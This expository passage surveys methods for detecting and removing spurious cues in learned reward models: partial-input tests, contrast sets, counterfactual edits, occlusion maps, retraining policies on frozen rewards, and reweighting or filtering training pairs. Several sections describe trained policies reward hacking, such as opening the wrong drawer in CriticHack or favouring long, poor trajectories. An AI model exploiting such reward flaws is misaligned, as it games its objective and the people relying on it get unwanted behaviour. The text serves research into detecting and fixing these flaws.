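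Guessing gives 50% because either trajectory is equally likely to come first, so neither label is more common. Ties count as half right. With 1,000 independent pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 47% and 53%.

The tests that shuffle the frames or remove the prompt have no fixed expected score, because the remaining input can contain legitimate evidence. Shuffled frames still show whether the cup reached the shelf, and an answer can be incoherent whatever the question was. If a model scores nearly as well on either test as a model with the full input, predicting the labels doesn't require the missing information.

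Some tests are uninformative for certain rewards. Shuffling whole frames doesn't change a reward that scores each frame separately and adds up the results, though it can affect a model that processes a video as a sequence, such as ReWiND. The time stamp test is uninformative for two frames from the same video, because the time stamp is the label. A more useful test for such pairs would mask the robot and the objects to check whether the background alone reveals the order.

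For T-REX and D-REX, the time stamp test would immediately reveal the effect of the rule about starting times. The first frame of an excerpt may already show the results of half an hour of play, such as the score or missing bricks, so the first frame of the whole trajectory is better for finding differences in setup or camera. What the border contains also depends on the task. In Pong, the paddles are close to the left and right edges, so a border strip can include them along with score displays and decoration.

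### Splitting the data

Splitting the pairs at random into training and test sets would make the test scores misleading. Each of D-REX's Atari trajectories, for example, appeared in roughly 800 pairs. After a random split, nearly every test pair would consist of excerpts from trajectories that also appear in training pairs. The model could then order the test pair using memorized cues that identify each trajectory, even if those cues predict nothing in new trajectories.

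The developer should therefore split the trajectories before forming pairs, and keep all excerpts from one trajectory on the same side of the split. Trajectories that share a starting layout, a recording session or a prompt also belong together. Xu and Gao, for example, kept all runs of the same task on one side, and resampled whole groups of runs to estimate the uncertainty.

When a rule ranks one language model above another, answers from both models appear on both sides of such a split, which is appropriate for detecting a difference in style between them. Testing on answers from two other models would show whether the cue is specific to the original pair or common to larger and smaller models in general.

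Trying several simple rules and reporting the best one also inflates the score, because one of them may do well by luck. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) avoid this by choosing the best rule on a random half of the runs, scoring it on the other half, and averaging over many splits. They then report how much better a method does than that rule.

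### When the cue points the wrong way

Suppose a developer tests a reward model on 1,000 held-out pairs. A rule that always picks the longer trajectory is right on 780 of them, and the reward model is right on 820.

| | Longer trajectory ranks higher | Shorter trajectory ranks higher | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |
| "Longer wins" is right | 780 | 0 | 780 |
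| Reward model is right | 770 | 50 | 820 |
| Reward model's accuracy | 99% | 23% | 82% |

Only the 220 pairs in which the longer trajectory is worse can distinguish a reward model that judges quality from one that measures length. In the 780 pairs in the first column, both would choose the longer trajectory. This model got 50 of the 220 right, compared with 110 expected from guessing and about 180 from a model with the same overall accuracy that ignored length. Its overall accuracy of 82%, four points above the length rule, suggests that it has learned something besides length, but doesn't show how poorly it does on these pairs.

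The reward model chose the longer trajectory in 940 of the 1,000 pairs, made up of the 770 it got right in the first column and the 170 it got wrong in the second. The 23% accuracy in the second column matters most because a policy trained on this reward can learn to produce long, poor trajectories, and the model is wrong on most pairs in which the longer trajectory is worse. With 220 independent pairs, the 95% range is about 17% to 28%, so chance doesn't explain a result this far below 50%.

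With automatic ordering, however, the labels may be wrong on many of these pairs. A noisier run sometimes, by luck, survives longer and plays better than a cleaner one, but the rule still ranks it lower. If this were true of 100 of the 220 pairs, a perfect judge of quality would agree with only 120 labels, or 55%. The developer should therefore check a sample of these pairs, against the true reward or by watching them, before concluding that the reward model is at fault.

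Xu and Gao call the accuracy on such pairs residual accuracy. They also count gains, where the full model is right and the simple rule is wrong, and losses, where the reverse is true. In the example there are 50 gains and 10 losses, so the reward model leads by 40. In one of their benchmarks, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one turn of a run at a time each found the error in 82 of 163 failed runs. Both found the error in only 36 runs, and GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 errors that the classifier missed, so the two detected quite different errors despite their equal totals.

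A comparison with a simple rule should also count the errors that only the rule finds. On a set of 168 video-agent runs, GPT-4.1 found 27 (60%) of the errors missed by a rule that always names the final step. But it missed 39 errors that the rule found, so it did worse overall.

Li and colleagues made a similar split for their image reward models, using a text-only model as the simple rule. On datasets other than the training set, the full model's accuracy was on average 39.5 points lower on examples the text-only model got wrong than on those it got right. Even with images, the full models evidently often made the same mistakes as the text-only ones.

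### A high score does not show that the reward uses the cue

A partial-input test measures which cues are available in the data, but it doesn't show whether a particular model relies on them. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) traces that question to work on NLI by Srikanth and Rudinger, who proposed answering it by changing the input and checking whether the prediction changes.

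The ALFAgent runs show that a model's reliance on a spurious cue can depend heavily on its training. Xu and Gao filled the empty steps after each error with plausible reasoning, so the place where the reasoning stopped no longer revealed the error. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9. Neither had trained on the benchmark or used the cue much. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, lost 4.5 points before training on the benchmark's labels. After that training, it scored almost 100% on the original runs but 31 to 36 points lower on the runs with added reasoning. An even smaller model with the same training lost 98 to 99 points.

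Like the trained judges, a reward model trained on automatically ordered pairs learns from data that contain the cue. A high score on partial input is therefore a stronger warning sign for this reward model than for a general language model asked to judge the same trajectories.

### A low score does not clear the data

Feng and colleagues built a dataset to show how badly the hypothesis-only test can fail. They made three copies of every SNLI example, one with each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than guess, because it sees each hypothesis equally often with every label. A model that also reads the premise can be right every time by copying the label, without understanding the hypothesis.

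A premise-only test would detect that trick, so a second one puts one code word in the premise and one in the hypothesis, and makes the label depend on the combination. Each code word appears equally often with every label, so the label can be predicted perfectly from the two sentences together but not from either one alone.

A milder case occurs in the real SNLI data. A hypothesis-only model based on BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 70.1%. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, eliminating 15% of the errors. For example, the model now correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction when the only premise word it saw was "camera". Photo captions often describe people smiling at a camera, and the workers who wrote the hypotheses often contradicted such captions by saying that someone was crying.

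Trajectories can also contain combined cues. Naagarajan and Streif studied language-model agents that served simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The final state of the database determined whether a run succeeded. A randomly chosen failed run was longer than a successful one 74% of the time for the airline but 46% of the time for the shop, where failed runs tended to be slightly shorter.

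Tests that withhold part of the input can miss a cue that combines two features. In an extreme case, longer trajectories always win on one task and shorter ones always win on another, with equally many pairs from each. A model given only the length scores 50%. A model given only the first frame also scores 50%, because that frame identifies the task, which is the same for both trajectories in a pair. A model given both can order every pair correctly. Testing each task separately would reveal the cue, but a developer can't test every possible combination of features.

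A low score may also mean only that the test model was too weak. On SNLI hypotheses, for example, the BERT model scored 70.1%, three points higher than the simple classifier. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out that even a successful test doesn't identify the cue. A first-frame model that scores 80% might be using the lighting, the layout or the color of the robot. Developers can also use partial-input tests to filter training data, but the filtering has the same limits.

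### Rewards that change little when the prompt does

Several researchers have examined finished reward models for language models by withholding or replacing the prompt. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, then used a reward model that predicts correctness to choose one. Across four benchmarks, a single solution was right 64.4% of the time, and the chosen solution was right 66.5% of the time. When the researchers removed the problem from the reward model's input, the chosen solution was still right 66.1% of the time.

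Researchers who removed the problem from the input concluded that the reward model evaluates a solution's coherence more than its relation to the problem. But a solution usually repeats the relevant numbers from the problem, and an arithmetic mistake is visible without it. Replacing the numbers in the problem with random ones changed the scores more than removing the problem did. The reward model therefore does compare the solution with the problem when it has both, even if it can score a solution without the problem.

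Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, replaced the prompts with others from the same dataset. For a reward model with strong benchmark results, the gap between two answers' scores stayed centered on its original value. They divided this gap into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the two answers, and a prompt-related part, which is the rest.

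Let Δ(x) be the gap between the two answers when the prompt is x, and σ the sigmoid function, which turns a gap into the probability that the first answer is better. The prompt-free gap g is the number for which

average over prompts of σ(Δ(x) − g) = 1/2,

where prompts more likely to have produced these answers count more. After subtracting g, the model favors neither answer on average. Suppose that two prompts are equally likely and that the gap is 3 with one and 1 with the other. Then g is 2, and the prompt-related parts are +1 and −1. The model prefers the same answer in both cases, mainly for reasons unrelated to the prompt. The average falls steadily as g rises, so a simple search finds the solution without training another model.

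To check what the prompt-free gap measures, Mao and colleagues selected pairs from a public preference dataset so that the longer answer won 80% of the time. During ordinary training, the gap grew rapidly in favor of longer answers. When they prioritized pairs with a small prompt-free gap, the reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs, rose from 50.6% to 55.8%, a clear improvement but still not far above guessing.

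*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains a decoder to recover the prompt from the answer. The researchers tested it on answers paired with rewrites that kept the facts but changed the style.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a real reward may not divide into a sum of two parts, and they don't use the prompt-related part as a score. The prompt-free part also differs from the spurious part. Clear writing improves an answer to almost any question, so a good reward should have some prompt-free part. A spurious cue can also depend on the prompt. If a reward model favors long answers to open questions and short answers to factual ones, averaging over prompts would partly cancel the preference for length, and the prompt-free gap would understate it.

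## Tests that change one feature at a time

A developer can test whether a trained reward model relies on a cue in its training pairs by changing only that feature in a trajectory and measuring how much the score changes. The original and edited trajectories form a contrast pair, which is two inputs that differ in one chosen feature.

### Challenge sets and contrast sets

In language research, a challenge set collects examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that natural language inference models assume a premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this assumption gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", but the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains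 the same words.

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tests whether models judge that one sentence implies another just because the first contains all the words of the second. Its challenge set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The pairs cover this shortcut and two narrower versions of it, and each shortcut gives the right answer on half of its pairs. Four models trained on MultiNLI got nearly all of that half right. On the other half, where guessing would give 50%, most of their accuracies were below 10%. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set but 0% on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

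The training data are a more likely cause of this than difficult sentences. MultiNLI contains 2,158 training examples in which the word-overlap shortcut is right and only 261 in which it is wrong. Difficulty alone can't explain the result, because a confused model would score closer to 50%. Crowd workers found HANS hard, with 76% accuracy, but did about equally well on both halves.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses real test examples instead of templates. Experts slightly edited examples from ten datasets, usually so that the right answer changed. One task is to decide whether a sentence is true of two photographs, and changing "two" dogs to "three" made a true sentence false. On this task, a leading model of the time was right on 76.4% of the original examples and 61.1% of the edited ones. It got both an original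 and all its edited versions right in only 30.1% of the sets. On movie reviews, model accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, while people's accuracy hardly changed. People scored 6.8 points lower on the edited examples from a reading-comprehension dataset, so some edited examples are also harder.

Building a challenge set requires a guess about the shortcut, while a contrast set requires only knowledge of what should change the answer. Neither test can show that a model is free of shortcuts. Gardner and colleagues point out that a failure shows the model is wrong near those examples, but the editors can't cover every possible change, so a pass doesn't show that it is right.

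### Comparing two score changes

To test a reward model for a spurious cue, a developer needs two edits of the same trajectory: a cue edit, which changes the suspected cue and keeps the quality of the behavior fixed, and a quality edit, which makes the behavior better or worse and keeps the cue fixed. The scale of a learned reward is arbitrary, so the developer has to compare the effect of the cue edit with the effect of the quality edit. If the cue edit changes the reward by 5 points, that is large if dropping a cup lowers the reward by 2 points and small if it lowers the reward by 500.

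Suppose a robot carries a cup to a shelf, speed doesn't matter, and the trajectory has a learned return of 20. When the developer makes the robot wait 100 steps before it sets off, the return rises to 26. When the robot instead drops the cup at the end, with the number of steps unchanged, the return falls to 17. Waiting 100 steps adds 6 points and dropping the cup subtracts 3, so about 50 steps of waiting make up for a dropped cup.

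Applying both edits to one trajectory gives a case like those in HANS, where the cue and the quality conflict. If the two effects are additive, a robot that waits 100 steps and then drops the cup has a return of 23, more than the 20 for a prompt, successful delivery. Automatically ordered data may contain no such trajectory, but a developer with a simulator can make one.

The table gives possible edits for each kind of cue.

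| Cue | Cue edit | Quality edit |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Let the robot idle for 100 steps before it starts | Let it drop the cup, in the same number of steps |
| Image | Repaint the gripper, the background or the displayed score | Put the cup on the floor instead of the shelf in the last frames |
| Time | Insert a pause of 20 frames | Play the video backwards |
| Text | Rewrite the answer in another style with the same facts | Replace a correct fact with a wrong one of the same length |

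Reversing a video is a quality edit because it undoes the result while keeping the number of frames the same. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains video models on reversed clips, notes that reversal can turn opening into closing without changing the scene's static content. The edit doesn't suit every task, since a video of a robot wiping a table looks much the same in either direction.

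For text, *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the higher-ranked answer of a pair to neutralize its formatting, verbosity or tone, and leaves the other answer unchanged. It then records how much the gap between the two scores changes and whether the preference flips. For example, if the answers score 2.0 and 1.2 and the rewritten answer scores 0.9, the gap changes by 1.1, from 0.8 to −0.3, and the preference flips, which means it depended on the surface features. A pair with no valid rewrite gets a sensitivity of zero, the same as a pair whose scores don't change, so a low average could partly reflect missing rewrites.

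*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) edits one quality attribute of an answer rather than a spurious cue. Its theory assumes that the spurious attributes stay exactly the same. A language model that corrects a fact may also change the answer's length or tone, so the developer should measure the supposedly fixed features after each edit. As a control, the developer can have the same model rewrite the answer without changing its quality or the cue. Any change in score then comes from the rewriting itself.

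### Why the edited trajectory should be possible

Copying one frame of a hopping robot 100 times lengthens its trajectory but also leaves the robot hanging in mid-air. If the reward model scores each state separately, the total score counts the reward for one good moment 100 times, which no policy could achieve. If the model processes whole sequences, the motion is unlike any in its training data. A high score would not show in either case that a policy could gain by waiting.

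A safer method is to return the simulator to an earlier state and run it forward with different actions. The robot then really stands still, and every later state follows from the physics. For images, the developer can change an object's color in the simulator and render the frames again, which avoids the visible edges that painting can leave. A real robot can't return to an exact earlier state, so the closest substitute is to make a new recording with one feature changed, such as the color of the gripper.

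The quality of an edited video is also uncertain. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) gives an example in which frames 24 to 55 of a robot clip are removed and the rest is stretched to the original length. An object may then appear to jump, but according to the paper, the edit alone doesn't establish a physical violation. Someone has to watch the clip before treating a high score as an error.

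An impossible input can still help to reveal what a reward model computes. It just doesn't show that a policy could exploit the result.

### A reward for the absence of a goal

Michaud and colleagues used such inputs in a grid world where an agent has to reach a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. As in their Atari experiments, they trained a network by regression on the true rewards of an expert's transitions. The network took two 11-by-11 images as input, one from before the step and one from after.

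They first computed a saliency map, which showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the later image. This was surprising because the agent hides the goal when it covers it, so applying the true rule requires the earlier image to locate the goal. They guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule: output 0 if a goal is visible in the later image and 1 if not. The two rules always agree on the expert's transitions.

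To test the guess, they made transitions by hand.

| Transition | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one of them | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goals, with the agent on one of them | 1 | Strongly negative |

The results confirmed that the reward depends on visible goals, and the last row added that each further goal lowers it.

They then trained policies in a new environment with a goal in both corners. The learned reward there was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, so its values were wrong at the goals, where they mattered most. Yet policies trained on it earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. This is probably because covering either goal leaves one fewer in view, so the learned reward still rises when the agent reaches a goal.

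The same reward could fail completely in a different environment. Michaud and colleagues imagine one with an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. The learned reward would send the agent straight to that object, and the true return would be zero. Whether a wrong rule does harm therefore depends on what the policy can do in its environment, which can't be determined by editing the input.

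### Counterfactual trajectories from a search

Editing by hand is slow. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) automated the search for informative comparisons in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*. Their method takes part of a trajectory, generates an alternative that starts in the same state but continues with different actions, and shows a user both versions with their average rewards. If a car that drives straight gets 4 and one that swerves gets 2, the user might guess that the reward penalizes swerving. Because the simulator runs every action, the alternative is always one that could occur in the simulated environment.

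The search scores each comparison on six criteria. The two versions should be short and similar, except for a clear difference in reward. The alternative should be something a policy trained on the reward might do. The comparison should start from a state where the choice of action matters, and it should add something to earlier comparisons. One algorithm searches a tree of possible actions. A faster one departs from the original for a few actions and then lets the policy continue.

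Wehner and colleagues tested this on a grid world in which an agent rescues people from a burning building. They learned the reward from 1,000 unranked expert trajectories. They used a neural network in place of human users, training it on 800 comparisons, described by 46 hand-made features, to predict the rewards of new trajectories. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards. The network predicted better when trained on comparisons from the tree search than on those from the faster method, and much worse when trained on random comparisons.

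The method is better at suggesting cues than at testing them. The two versions start in the same state but may then differ in several ways, so the user can't tell which difference changed the reward. The search also favors large differences in reward, whether or not they are justified, while a test needs cases where the reward changes and the quality doesn't. The method would also miss a survival bonus, because it averages the reward over steps. An alternative that idles for twice as long at the same reward per step has the same average, although its return is twice as high.

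### Saliency and occlusion maps

Saliency maps like the one for the grid world work well when single pixels carry meaning. For larger images, researchers often make occlusion maps by covering or blurring one region at a time and recording how much the output changes. For T-REX and D-REX, Brown and colleagues replaced one 3-by-3-pixel square at a time with the game's background color in each of the four input frames and added up the absolute changes in reward.

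Most of the maps looked sensible, even for games where the learned reward extrapolated badly. The table compares these maps for T-REX, which learned from demonstrations by partly trained agents, ranked by true score. The third column describes how well learned returns tracked true returns, including for playthroughs better than any demonstration.

| Game | Main regions highlighted | Match with true returns | Best demonstration | T-REX policy |
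|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Enemy ships and shots | Good | 1,332 | 3,335.7 |
| Seaquest | Nearby enemies and the submarine | Good | 600 | 747.3 |
| Pong | The ball, and to some extent the paddles | Weak | −6 | −2.0 |
| Hero | The character, the maze and an explosion | Weak | 13,235 | 0 |
| Q\*bert | The stairs | Weak | 800 | 32,345.8 |

A developer looking at the map for Hero would see no sign that the policy would score zero. The Pong map highlights the ball, as a map for a perfect reward would, but the reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. On Q\*bert, the policy succeeded by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. D-REX's Pong map, from noise-ordered trajectories, highlighted artifacts outside the playing field. This was a warning sign, but the map doesn't show that the artifacts caused the policy to lose.

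The maps record absolute changes, so they show where the reward is sensitive but not whether it rises or falls. A reward for hitting the ball and a reward for missing it could have the same map. Covering a region also can't reveal a constant reward per step, such as a pure survival bonus, because that reward doesn't depend on what the picture contains.

Maps are more useful for choosing what to edit. In Space Invaders, the frame with the highest T-REX reward had no aliens left and undamaged barriers, and the map highlighted the barriers. The reward might depend on the missing aliens, the undamaged barriers, or both. Rendering the frame once with damaged barriers and once with the aliens put back would show whether each feature affects the reward, in which direction, and by how much.

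Even when an edit is done correctly, the change in reward doesn't show how a policy trained on that reward will behave. Michaud and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by a large positive number changes all the outputs but not the best policy, while a small change, such as swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states, can alter the policy substantially. The only way to find out is to train a policy, as they did in their test with the Seaquest score.

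### Training a fresh policy on the frozen reward

Edits can test only the cues that a developer thinks of. To look for others, the developer can freeze the reward model, train a new policy on it from random starting weights, and watch what the policy does. Training searches for any behavior that the reward overrates, whether or not the developer thought of it.

Many preference-learning methods train a reward model and a policy together, and researchers report how well that policy performs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether the finished reward models could also be used to train new policies. They used the true reward to simulate preferences between trajectories that the original policy produced as it learned.

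On HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training, up to 8 million steps, improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. With 1 million steps, the compared excerpts covered a wide range of true rewards. With 8 million, most excerpts showed skilled running, so the reward model had little data on the clumsy movement of an untrained policy. They suggest that this gap made the new policies worse, but they didn't test it separately.

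A small environment with two rooms made the failure easier to see. The true reward is for staying in the inner room, and the original policies mostly stayed there, so the data contained little about the outer one. Single reward networks sometimes predicted higher rewards for states in the outer room than for any state in the data. Some policies trained on a single network did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original, probably because the networks' errors in the outer room partly canceled.

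T-REX and D-REX always train a fresh policy on a frozen reward, so their published scores already come from this test. D-REX's noisiest trajectories also include random play, so its reward model trains on examples of beginner-like behavior. A time ordering made only from the later stages of an agent's training would lack such examples.

Later studies found similar failures, though not in every case. In *EvIL* (2024), a paper on learning rewards from demonstrations, new policies trained on the final reward got a negative return on Ant and stopped improving too early on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. Averaging several reward models and restarting the policy during reward learning largely fixed these problems. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), new policies usually did slightly worse than the original ones on a simulated walker, but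 some did better on a four-legged robot.

The length of training also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on corrected rewards for three simulated tasks, and all came close to the best possible performance. But in a glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps as during the repair. That may be sensible for a finished product, but a tester should train for longer, because extra optimization exposes the remaining errors.

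*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes retraining as an expensive and noisy test, and warns that the result can depend on the algorithm, the network and the amount of computation. A bad policy may also mean that reinforcement learning failed on a good reward. Tien and colleagues checked whether the learned reward scored the bad policy above a good one, which would mean the reward was at fault.

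The developer also has to look at more than the success rate. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using the frozen Robometer model as the reward. The starting policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened a wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points, and the rate of wrong-drawer failures when the policies ran on a real robot.

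| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 24.2% |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 | 10.0% |
| Robometer on edited frames | +14.1 | +1.9 | 10.8% |

Success rose with the ordinary Robometer reward, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the problem. Overall accuracy also hid it, because a random success scored above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Most failures made little progress and scored low, while opening the wrong drawer resembled progress and scored higher. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

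Luo and colleagues used this explanation to predict the problem from the starting policy's attempts. An outcome should become more common if it scores higher than the attempts it can replace. In a block-stacking task, they predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong block. After training, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

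The last row of the drawer table combines retraining with an edit. Before scoring each attempt, the researchers re-rendered its frames with every object that the instruction didn't name in its original position. The upper drawer, which was partly open at the start, therefore looked as if the robot hadn't moved it. The increase in wrong-drawer failures nearly disappeared, which is strong evidence that moving the wrong drawer had earned the extra reward. Because these policies didn't start from random weights, the experiment may have missed other errors that a policy trained from scratch would find.

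## Removing a cue from the training data

A developer who finds that a reward model relies on episode length can retrain it on data in which length is hidden or no longer predicts rank. Language researchers have tried four ways to do this: deleting the cue from each example, rebalancing the examples, filtering out easy ones, and adding new ones.

### Deleting the cue from the input

The simplest remedy is to hide the cue, as T-REX and D-REX did by masking the score. This fails if the rest of the input reveals the same information. In Breakout, for example, a network could estimate a masked score from the missing bricks.

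Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, measured this kind of leakage in movie reviews. They paid crowd workers to reverse each review's verdict while changing as little as possible. They then deleted the changed passages from about 1,700 original reviews and trained classifiers on what remained. The remaining text was compatible with either verdict, but three simple classifiers still labeled 58% to 60% of intact test reviews correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Two classifiers based on pretrained language models did no better than guessing. Although the deleted passages were legitimate evidence rather than a spurious cue, the text left after removing a spurious cue can reveal it in the same way.

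To check for leakage, a developer can train a network to predict the hidden cue from what remains. If the network can accurately predict a game's score from frames where the score is masked, the mask hides very little. Deleting a cue can also remove useful information, such as the oxygen level in Seaquest. A reward model can still learn a survival bonus from excerpts cut to equal length.

### Matching and reweighting pairs

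The cue can stay in the input if it no longer predicts rank. In the earlier example of 1,000 held-out pairs, the longer trajectory ranked higher in 780 and the shorter one in 220. If the training pairs have the same split, deleting 560 of the 780 at random leaves 440 pairs, and the longer trajectory ranks higher in half of them.

Weighting the pairs achieves the same balance without deleting any. Multiplying the loss by 500/780 = 0.64 for each of the 780 pairs and by 500/220 = 2.27 for each of the 220 gives both groups a total weight of 500. This adds variance, because the 220 pairs now count more heavily. By a standard formula, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, the effective sample is 686 pairs, more than the 440 left after deletion. However, *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis of large networks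 that favored deletion over weighting.

Both methods also magnify labeling errors. If the ordering rule mislabeled 100 of the 220 pairs and none of the 780, errors make up 10% of the original data but 23% after deletion or weighting.

Balancing the number of wins between longer and shorter trajectories doesn't always remove the length cue. Suppose that longer winners exceed the losers by 300 steps on average, while shorter winners fall short by only 50. Even with equal numbers of each, the ranking loss initially favors a positive constant reward per step, because that reward lowers the loss on the first group more than it raises it on the second. The developer therefore also has to match the sizes of the differences, for example by balancing the pairs separately within each 100-step band of length difference.

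*Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) extended weighting to artifacts that nobody has listed. The researchers trained a model on the hypotheses alone to estimate P, the probability of each example's true label, and weighted the example by 1/P. For the 1,000 pairs, a length-only model would estimate P as 0.78 and 0.22, giving weights of 1.28 and 4.55, the same ratio as before.

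Small errors in P matter when P is close to zero. An estimate of 0.01 instead of 0.02 doubles the weight from 50 to 100. Zhang and colleagues therefore used

1 / ((1 − ε)P + ε),

where a larger ε makes the weights more equal. With ε = 0.01, the same two estimates give weights of 50 and 34. The table shows the accuracy of a full NLI model on its own test set, on the hard part of that set (the examples a hypothesis-only model gets wrong) and on JOCI, a dataset whose creators paired sentences automatically and had people judge them.

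| Training data | Weights | Own test set | Hard part | JOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | None | 87.0% | 73.8% | 45.6% |
| SNLI | Strong (ε = 0.01) | 78.9% | 75.4% | 46.2% |
| SNLI | Mild (ε = 0.1) | 83.6% | 76.0% | 47.8% |
| MultiNLI | None | 76.2% | 66.2% | 41.2% |
| MultiNLI | Strong (ε = 0.02) | 66.7% | 62.2% | 48.6% |
| MultiNLI | Mild (ε = 0.1) | 71.5% | 66.1% | 48.8% |

Some loss on the original test set is expected, since the artifacts help there. But the strong weights, which came closest to making the labels unpredictable from the hypothesis, gave worse results than the mild ones in every column, including those for transfer to other data.

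*DynaCF* weights the human preference pairs used to train reward models for text. It reduces a pair's weight when changing the style of the winning answer changes the gap between the two scores. The weight is 1 minus this sensitivity, with a minimum of 0.1. If the gap changes by 0.4 and the preference doesn't flip, the weight is 0.6. On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where style is a poor guide to quality, the weighting raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0%. Accuracy on the easy part barely changed (91.3% to 91.1%). Guessing gives 50%, so the model was no longer misled on the hard pairs, but it still judged them no better than chance.

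When the researchers computed the weights only once, before training, accuracy on the hard part fell to 38.5%. They explain that an untrained reward model doesn't yet rely on the cues, so its sensitivity can't show which pairs will cause problems. They did not train a policy on the resulting rewards.

### Filtering out easy pairs

If a weak model can label an example correctly, a stronger model may be able to do so without learning the task. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a dataset of commonsense questions and AFLite, an algorithm that uses this idea to remove artifacts without anyone having to identify them first.

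1. Train a network on a small sample, set that sample aside, and use the network to turn every other example into a list of numerical features.
2. Split the examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and test it on the other.
3. Compute each example's predictability, the share of these tests in which the classifiers labeled it correctly.
4. Remove the most predictable examples and repeat, until few predictable ones remain or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

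Le Bras and colleagues reduced SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000 in this way and trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on the remaining examples. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on the HANS sentence pairs for which the word-overlap shortcut, or one of its two narrower versions, gives the wrong answer.

| Training data | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
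| Random third | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Third kept by AFLite | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Filtering also had drawbacks. With a stricter filter that kept 92,000 examples, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original data to 62.6% on the filtered data. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the filter had probably removed some examples that were easy for legitimate reasons. On images, losing training data hurt accuracy more than filtering helped. A classifier trained on all of ImageNet, a large photo collection, got 20.6% of a set of difficult photos right. Training on the 40% that AFLite kept gave 10.4%, and training on a random 40% gave 8.5%.

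For ordered trajectories, the developer would filter pairs with a weak model, such as one whose only input is the trajectories' lengths. Removing every pair this model predicts correctly would delete all 780 in which the longer trajectory ranks higher. In the remaining 220, the shorter one always ranks higher, so the cue would be reversed rather than removed. AFLite limits this problem by removing examples in small batches and retraining its classifiers after each batch.

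When trajectories are ordered by noise, the easiest pairs to order are often those with very different noise levels, which also have the most reliable labels. A filter against easy pairs would tend to discard these and keep pairs with similar noise levels, which D-REX discarded from its robot data because their order was doubtful.

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to separate usefully difficult examples from likely errors. The method records the probability a model assigns to the true label after each pass through the training data. An example is easy if this probability is always high, hard if it is always low, and ambiguous if it varies a lot. Training on the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande gave 87.6% accuracy on a separate test of the same skill, compared with 86.0% for the full dataset and 86.6% for a third chosen by AFLite. Accuracy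 on WinoGrande itself fell from 79.7% with the full dataset to 78.7% with the ambiguous third.

The model still needed some easy examples. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained it on only the most ambiguous 17% of the examples, it learned nothing, but it did learn when they replaced a tenth of those with easy ones.

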